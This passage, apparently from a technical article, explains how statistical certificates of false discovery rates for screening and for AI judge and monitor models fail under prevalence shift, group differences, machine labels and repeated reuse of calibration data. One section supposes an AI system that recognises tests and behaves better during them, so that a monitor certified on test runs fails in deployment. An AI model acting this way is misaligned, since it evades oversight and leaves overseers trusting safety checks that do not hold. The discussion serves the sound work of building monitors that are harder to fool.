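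true FDP / a ≤ (sum of the e-values of wrong items) / m.

The right side doesn't depend on the choice of selection. If one computed every new item's weight from its true label, all m e-values would average exactly 1, and the wrong items' e-values would not change. The right side therefore averages at most 1.

P-values can't provide this guarantee. In the example where the scientist raises α in five-point steps and every discovery is false, the ratio of the true FDP to the reported level averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or 3.6. With one-point steps it averages 5.2, and it grows without limit as the steps get finer.

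### What the ratio leaves open

The average FDP can exceed the average estimate even when the ratio of FDP to estimate averages at most 1. Suppose that in half of all batches the estimate is 10% and none of the accepted items are wrong, while in the other half the estimate is 50% and all of them are wrong. The ratio is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, but the average FDP is 50% and the average estimate is 30%. Zhu and Simeone show that bounding the average ratio by 1 is approximately equivalent to bounding the average FDP by the average estimate when the estimate varies little. The two are exactly equivalent if the user fixes the level beforehand.

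The guarantee is also weak for any single batch, because the FDP can be twice its estimate in as many as half of all batches. Zhu and Simeone prove that the probability of the FDP exceeding the estimate by more than any fixed margin goes to zero as the calibration sample and the batch both grow, but this doesn't help a laboratory with 85 calibration items.

They tested the method on several datasets, including one of exactly that size, on student recruitment, and a much larger one of sensor readings from space shuttles. They compared it with three other ways to choose after looking:

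- The Benjamini–Hochberg level of the chosen selection had an average ratio above 1, so it was too optimistic.
- Choosing α on half of the calibration data and running the procedure on the other half was valid, but often selected too few items.
- The simultaneous bounds of Song and colleagues were valid but loose at the chosen selection.

The e-value method had the average ratio closest to 1. On the shuttle data, it was required to select at least 10% of each batch and did so in every run, while conformal selection with a fixed α matched to the average estimate selected less than 10% in some runs. On a dataset of musk molecules, however, the e-value method sometimes reached the required size only with a larger FDP.

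For the weights, Zhu and Simeone use the odds that the model assigns to a good outcome, raised to a power of 3 on artificial data and 50 on the real datasets. At a power of 50, odds that are 10% higher give a weight 117 times as large, so one confident mistake by the model in the calibration sample can ruin nearly all the e-values. The theorem holds even if the operator chooses the selection after seeing the data, but it doesn't allow them to choose the power that way, so they should tune the power on separate data.

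### Which promise suits which user

A laboratory that screens many libraries and can choose α in advance should use Benjamini–Hochberg. Its losses from false discoveries average out over many screens, so it has no reason to give up discoveries to limit the false ones in each screen. It must then keep to that α even when a screen yields few discoveries.

If the laboratory has a fixed number of places to fill in each screen, it can't also fix α, so the e-value method fits better. The laboratory can use the estimate to see roughly how many false discoveries each additional place would add, and over many screens the ratio of the true FDP to the estimate averages at most 1. For exploratory work with suitable p-values, median control offers similar freedom, and its guarantee for a single batch is easier to explain.

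A company with one library and an expensive follow-up experiment has no later screens to make up for a bad one, so it needs the simultaneous bound and should choose δ with that experiment in mind. If it already knows its p-value cutoff, it should compute the bound for that cutoff alone, which in the running example lowers the bound from about 11% to 8.7%.

Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee is an average over many calibration samples, so an operator who uses the same unlucky sample for a new batch every day can have a higher FDP every day. For outlier detection, Song and colleagues use their simulations to correct the p-values themselves, so that with probability at least 1 − δ they are valid for the one calibration sample the operator has. With 1,000 clean calibration items and δ = 5%, a p-value of 1.6% would rise to 2.3% if the correction had to hold only at that rank. Because it has to hold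 at all ranks, the p-value rises somewhat further. Given a calibration sample for which the correction holds, the corrected p-values of clean items in each batch are valid and independent, so Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the average FDP over future days at or below α.

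## Where the guarantees stop holding in deployment

That long-run control depends on each day's items coming from the same population as the calibration sample. The procedures account for chance variation in the calibration sample but not for a change in the population, and labeling more items from the old population doesn't correct for such a change. One common change is that the cases the system looks for become rarer.

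### When true cases become rarer

Suppose a fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent payments and flags 1% of honest ones. The table shows what it does with 10,000 payments.

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Fraudulent payments flagged | Honest payments flagged | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |

The detector treats each kind of payment the same way in both rows. Write π for the prevalence (the share of true cases), h for the share of true cases it catches, and f for the share of other items it flags. The odds that a flagged item is wrong are

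FDR / (1 − FDR) = (f / h) × (1 − π) / π.

When the prevalence of fraud falls from 10% to 1%, the ratio of honest to fraudulent payments rises from 9 to 99. If the detector's error rates stay the same, the odds that a flagged payment is honest rise elevenfold. To return to an FDR of 10% while still catching 80% of fraud, the detector could flag at most 0.09% of honest payments.

The operator can notice this change without labels, because the share of payments flagged falls from 8.9% to 1.8%. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) bases an alarm on this idea, using a bound on the acceptance rate that holds with high probability while the population stays the same. If h and f haven't changed, the operator can also calculate the new prevalence as (1.79% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 1%. But the alarm misses any change that doesn't affect the acceptance rate. For example,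 a judge model might still accept 30% of verdicts while the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong rises from 5% to 20%.

### Prevalence in conformal selection

Batch methods have the same weakness if their p-values count the good calibration items. The selection p-value of Jin and Candès divides by the total number of calibration items, while the outlier p-value uses only the bad ones. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) compares the two when the share of bad items is p in the calibration sample and r in the new batch.

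Take p = 20%, r = 80% and a target of 10%. The selection p-value is then about a fifth of the bad-only one, so running Benjamini–Hochberg on it at 10% is like running it on the bad-only p-values at 50%. The average FDP can be as high as that level times the share of bad items in the batch, or 50% × 80% = 40%. In large samples the worst case is

r × min(1, α/p),

and Choi proves that some scores come arbitrarily close to it. The guarantee survives if bad items are at least as common in the calibration sample as in the batch. A laboratory can easily violate this condition, because its records may contain mostly successful molecules while a new library contains mostly failures.

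Using only the bad calibration items removes the dependence on prevalence, as long as bad items' scores have the same distribution in both populations. But with k bad calibration items, no p-value can be below 1/(k + 1), so Benjamini–Hochberg must accept at least m/(α(k + 1)) of m candidates or none at all. For 2,000 candidates, 199 bad calibration items and a 10% target, the minimum is 100. If the library holds only 30 good molecules, at least 70% of any selection is false, so the procedure can keep its average FDP below 10% only by usually selecting nothing.

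More bad calibration items lower this minimum, but they also make the procedure more sensitive to a few odd items. With 999 bad calibration items, the minimum is 20. In one of Choi's worst cases, 80% of the 2,000 candidate molecules in each library are bad, and on average 1.5% of the bad ones score higher than every calibration item. At least 20 bad molecules score this high in 82% of libraries, and the procedure then accepts only bad ones.

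Choi also tested the methods on AqSolDB, a collection of nearly 10,000 molecules with measured solubility. A model selected highly soluble molecules from 2,000 candidates (80% bad), using 999 calibration molecules (20% bad) and a target of 10%. In the last column of the table, the bad calibration molecules came disproportionately from those that dissolve better in oil than in water. These are presumably easy to recognise as insoluble, which makes the bad candidates look good by comparison. Each entry gives the average FDP and, in brackets, the share of soluble molecules found.

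| Items used for calibration | Bad items drawn evenly | Bad items drawn unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| All 999 old molecules | 39% (72%) | 62% (94%) |
| Only the bad ones among them | 4% (8%) | 21% (40%) |
| Bad old ones plus 100 new labelled molecules | 8% (16%) | 18% (35%) |
| 100 new labelled molecules alone | 3% (7%) | 3% (7%) |
| 500 new labelled molecules alone | 8% (15%) | 7% (14%) |

The laboratory draws the new molecules at random from the library's own population and labels them before it screens the rest. Only the last two rows meet the target in both columns without relying on the old data. If the old bad molecules are representative, adding them to 100 new labels more than doubles the share of soluble molecules found, but 100 new labels are too few to establish whether the old molecules are representative. The laboratory also has to choose its method beforehand, because the guarantees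 don't cover running several methods and keeping the longest list.

### Groups inside the average

A certificate can also hold for the whole population and fail for part of it. Suppose the 300 accepted verdicts in the running example come from two groups:

| Group | Accepted | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 270 | 9 | 3.3% |
| Legal questions | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 300 | 15 | 5% |

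The overall certificate is correct, but it is little use to someone who asks only legal questions. It also depends on the mix of questions. Even if the judge gets no worse at legal or other questions, the overall FDR rises to 10% when legal questions grow from 10% to 40% of accepted verdicts, and to 11.7% when they reach 50%.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested certified thresholds on simulated data from six groups, with a permitted failure probability of 10%. When calibration and test data both mixed all six groups, the false discovery rate exceeded its target in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the target in 9% to 30% of trials. They then used real images and fakes from seven image generators, where a wrong acceptance is a fake that passes as real. At a certified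 threshold with a 20% target, fakes made up at most 2% of accepted images for two generators, but 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM. In tests on generators absent from calibration, the threshold always failed if the test set included all three of the hardest generators, and never failed if it included at most one of them.

One option is to use the strictest threshold that any calibration group required. On the simulated data with a 10% target, this cut the failure rate of the Clopper–Pearson rule from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the share of items accepted from 62% to 2%. Even this threshold offers no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration sample.

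If the groups are known, the operator can certify each one separately and divide δ between them. In the example above, with δ = 2.5% for each group, the bounds are 6.2% for general questions and 39% for legal ones, so the system could keep answering general questions and send legal ones to a person. The operator must define the groups before seeing the labels, because groups chosen afterward may have low error rates in the sample only by chance.

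In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels certification requires. With a 10% target, a true error rate of 5% and δ = 5%, one group needs 179 accepted calibration items for an 80% chance of certification. Fifty groups need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407. The number of items each group needs therefore depends far more on how close the error rate is to the target than on the number of groups.

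Priye and colleagues also study how to merge small groups to certify more traffic. A planner given the true error rates would certify about 16 percentage points more traffic than one that balances group sizes. A planner given estimates gained only half a point, partly because it picked groupings that looked good by chance. Using separate labels to choose between candidate groupings raised the gain to six points. However, merging brings back the original problem, because a merged group can hide a smaller one with a high error rate.

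Items with similar scores form a group too. Suppose 15 of 300 accepted verdicts are wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 10 of those errors are among the 50 lowest-scoring verdicts, the error rate is 20% in that group and 2% among the other 250. The 5% is therefore not the chance that a particular verdict is wrong. Error rates from narrower groups would describe a verdict better, but each group would contain fewer labels, and a group containing only that verdict would have none.

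### Unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

Gogulapati states that *ShiftGuard*'s certificates don't extend to shifted data, although the name comes from its original aim of protecting a classifier against shift. Gogulapati ran no experiments on corrupted or unfamiliar images, so it is unknown how the thresholds would behave on them.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) used Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to set thresholds on CIFAR-100 images with a 15% error target. The thresholds were reliable on clean images, but their guarantees began to fail on corrupted ones, starting with those that had the largest failure probability δ. The paper suggests that a smaller δ might offset an expected amount of shift. This is a poor safety margin because it shrinks toward zero as the calibration sample grows. With a 10% target and δ = 0.05%, the observed error share can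 be at most 4.3% with 300 accepted items, but about 9.4% with 30,000. An operator who expects some shift should lower the error target α instead.

Moving a system to another site can also break the guarantee. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tests models that mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina. A threshold calibrated at one site to miss at most 15% of vessel pixels missed 27% at a harder site. The guarantee there is on the average miss rate, but the mechanism would be the same for the FDR.

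Sometimes the score stops ranking items well. *SIFT* reports on detectors that check whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. It measures them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random non-failure. Every existing detector lost at least 0.15 AUROC when it moved to a new subject, model or language. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages, which is no better than guessing, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. However, most changes in the detectors' verdicts came from random seeds rather than shift. This randomness does not break exchangeability if the calibration and deployment scores come from the same random process.

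### Reweighting old labels or collecting new ones

If the operator knows how the population has changed, importance weighting can adapt the old labels. Each calibration item gets a weight equal to how common such items are in deployment divided by how common they were in calibration. If legal questions go from 10% to 50% of accepted verdicts, each legal verdict gets a weight of 5 and each general one a weight of 0.56. The weighted error share is 11.7%, which is correct for the new mix, but half of the total weight now comes from only 30 legal labels. Aldirawi and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds on average when the weights are known, and their allowance for sampling error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

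The method also assumes that only the mix of items has changed, and that an item with given features is as likely to be wrong as before. The operator usually has to estimate the weights. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) proves finite-sample control when the weights are known, but only large-sample control when they are estimated. In the retinal experiment, a classifier could distinguish the sites almost perfectly. Hardly any old images resembled the new ones, so the estimated weights were practically unbounded and no useful threshold remained.

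Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, show that this difficulty is partly unavoidable. They aim to certify that a system answers at least a given share of questions in deployment and that at most a given share of those answers is wrong. If the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, some cases meet both requirements by a margin, but no valid procedure can certify them, however large the samples. Assuming that the weights are constant within a few categories fixed in advance makes certification possible but hard. Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with known weights and eight with estimated ones, with no violations in either case. When they moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the method did not certify it.

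A fresh random sample from deployment avoids the need for weights. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) recommends this for power grids, where an automatic controller changes the grid's state, creating conditions that no historical sample represents. Certifying an FDR at 10% still takes at least 29 accepted items, but they now come from the deployment population.

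In the retinal study, six labelled images from the new site were enough to restore the average guarantee. With the standard rule and a 15% limit, six is the smallest number that can work, and the six miss rates must add up to at most 7 × 0.15 − 1 = 0.05. This requires a very cautious threshold, and any single set of six images could still mislead the operator.

### Jev and calibration across benchmarks

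Some operators hope to avoid these problems by using a model whose scores are already probabilities. One such model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, answers questions about a text with probabilities and was trained with reinforcement learning meant to make them accurate. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests it on 44 benchmarks as a detector of ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and reward hacking.

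The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Over the pooled benchmarks it was 0.047, which is small. Within single benchmarks the median was 0.168, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.074 from sampling noise alone. On 24 of 31 benchmarks the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

Pooling can hide such gaps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose Jev assigns an 80% probability of failure to many items, half from each of two benchmarks. If 95% of them are failures on one benchmark and 65% on the other, the pooled failure rate is exactly 80%, but an operator who flags these items has an FDR of 5% on the first benchmark and 35% on the second.

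Jev still ranked items well, with a median AUROC of about 0.9, so the main problem was where to put the threshold. Guo and colleagues first tried a standard correction for prevalence that needs no labels, but it made the results worse. They then fitted a threshold on ten labelled items per benchmark. This raised the median F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, to 0.79, compared with 0.71 at a threshold of 50%. The gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, while on those with validated labels the fitted threshold lowered F1 by 0.025.

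Ten labels may improve a threshold, but they are too few to guarantee a low FDR. Even if all ten items passed the threshold and were correct, the 95% upper bound on the FDR would be 26%.

### Systems that behave differently under test

Exchangeability also fails if the monitored system can recognise a test and behaves better during it. Suppose a monitor clears 95% of acceptable outputs and 20% of harmful ones. If 2% of outputs are harmful in tests, 0.4% of cleared outputs are harmful. If 10% are harmful in real use, that share rises to 2.3%. A threshold certified on test runs to keep the share at or below 1% would then fail in deployment, although the monitor hasn't changed.

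If a system behaves differently in tests than in real use, a larger test set only measures its test behaviour more precisely. Reweighting by input features doesn't help either, because the system can respond differently to the same request depending on whether it treats the request as a test. The operator needs to draw calibration items at random from real use and label them afterwards, so that nothing distinguishes them from other items when the system processes them.

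### Labels from another model

Human labels are expensive, so operators often use another model to label the calibration sample. The certificate then limits how often accepted items disagree with the labelling model. Suppose that model correctly marks 15 of the 300 accepted verdicts as wrong but shares another 20 mistakes with the judge, perhaps because both are biased towards longer responses. The exact binomial test counts only the 15 errors and certifies a 10% limit, although 35 of the 300 verdicts (11.7%) are wrong, and more machine labels would strengthen the evidence for that wrong conclusion.

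Guo and colleagues found that label quality varied widely. On one set of harmful requests, Jev and an older judge model both agreed well with people, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). On a benchmark of unanswerable questions, two judges using the same official instructions had a kappa of only 0.05 with each other.

A label can also measure something other than its name suggests. One benchmark for sycophancy (undue deference to the user's opinion) in effect recorded whether the answer was correct. When the researchers gave Jev the true answer, its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.94 on the official label but fell from 0.71 to 0.29 on a label that recorded whether the answer moved towards the user's suggestion. An operator would therefore have learned little about sycophancy from a low FDR against the official label.

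Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine labels. The estimate is

FDR ≈ machine-labelled error share + average of (human label − machine label),

where 1 means wrong and 0 means right, and the average covers accepted items that have both labels. Suppose the labelling model marks 4% of 3,000 accepted verdicts as wrong. People check another 300 at random, find nine errors that the model missed, and clear three verdicts that it had marked wrong. The correction is (9 − 3)/300, or 2 percentage points, so the estimated FDR is 6%.

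The estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 using the 300 human labels alone, so the machine labels add little. If the labelling model disagreed with people on 1% of verdicts instead of 4%, the standard error would be about 0.7. When errors are rare, the labelling model has to be much more accurate than the judge it evaluates to be worth using.

These standard errors are large-sample approximations. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a version that combines the correction with betting tests to give a finite-sample guarantee. In every version, people must check a random sample, because checking only the disputed verdicts would miss the mistakes both models share.

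### One calibration sample for many versions

Even with perfect labels and a stable population, a calibration sample gives weaker protection as an operator reuses it. Suppose a team tests ten versions of a judge on the same 1,000 comparisons, each at δ = 5%, and builds them without looking at the results. By the union bound, the probability of certifying at least one bad version can be as high as 50%. If all ten versions were bad and each had its own independent sample, it could reach 40%. Similar versions tend to pass or fail together on a shared sample, which lowers the chance of any wrong certificate, but an unlucky sample may then lead the team to certify several bad versions in a row.

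The team can instead divide δ among the versions, as the Bonferroni correction does among thresholds. If the number of versions is open-ended, the first can get half of δ, the second a quarter, and so on. The tenth would then have a cutoff of about 0.005%, which allows 11 errors. Gogulapati notes that checking the same bounds against a second error target adds no risk.

Dividing δ among five versions is no longer enough if the results influence the next version. If the team learns only whether each version passed, there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for up to 31 possible versions over five rounds. Testing each at δ/31, or 0.16%, covers them all, and the running example's p-value of 0.13% would just pass. If the team stops at the first success, a cutoff of δ/5 is enough, because each round is reached only after failures and so has only one possible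 version. Once the team reads the individual errors and fixes them, the calibration items have become training data and no such count is possible.

Fresh labels for every version solve the adaptation problem, because no version can depend on a sample that the team hasn't yet drawn. The failure probabilities still add up, so a team that releases ten versions a year at δ = 5% could expect up to one wrong certificate every two years.

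### Tests that permit continuous checking

Labels often arrive gradually, and an operator will want to look at them as they come in. The betting tests described earlier allow this because the gambler's money over time is an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states that the guarantee of an e-process holds no matter when or how often anyone looks.

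Adaptive Learn then Test, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, runs such a game for every threshold on a list. After each batch of labels, the operator may choose which thresholds to test next, drop those that look hopeless and use the saved labels on promising ones, or stop. A simple way to keep the family-wise error rate at δ is to certify a threshold once its game has multiplied the stake by N/δ, where N is the length of the list. In the running example, the bets used earlier multiplied the stake by 139. At δ = 5%, that is enough for a list of six thresholds, which requires 120, but not for seven.

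An operator who keeps adding labels and picking a new threshold needs a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides such bounds for conformal risk control. It also proves that if the safety margin is too small, the risk at the recalibrated threshold will exceed the target infinitely often.

The operator can use the same kind of game to detect a shift after deployment. They label a random sample of accepted items and bet that the FDR is above 10%, multiplying their money by 1.9 after each wrong item and by 0.9 after each right one. They raise an alarm if the money reaches 20 times the original stake. As long as the FDR stays at or below 10%, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. If the FDR is 20% from the start, an alarm takes about 70 labels.

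A long period of good performance delays the alarm, because the gambler keeps losing money during it. After 100 items at an FDR of 5%, the gambler typically has about a thousandth of the stake left. If the FDR then rose to 20%, the alarm would take about 220 more labels. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new game each month. With δ divided among twelve games, the gambler must reach 240 times the stake in a game before the alarm sounds, which takes about 125 labelled items at an FDR of 20%.
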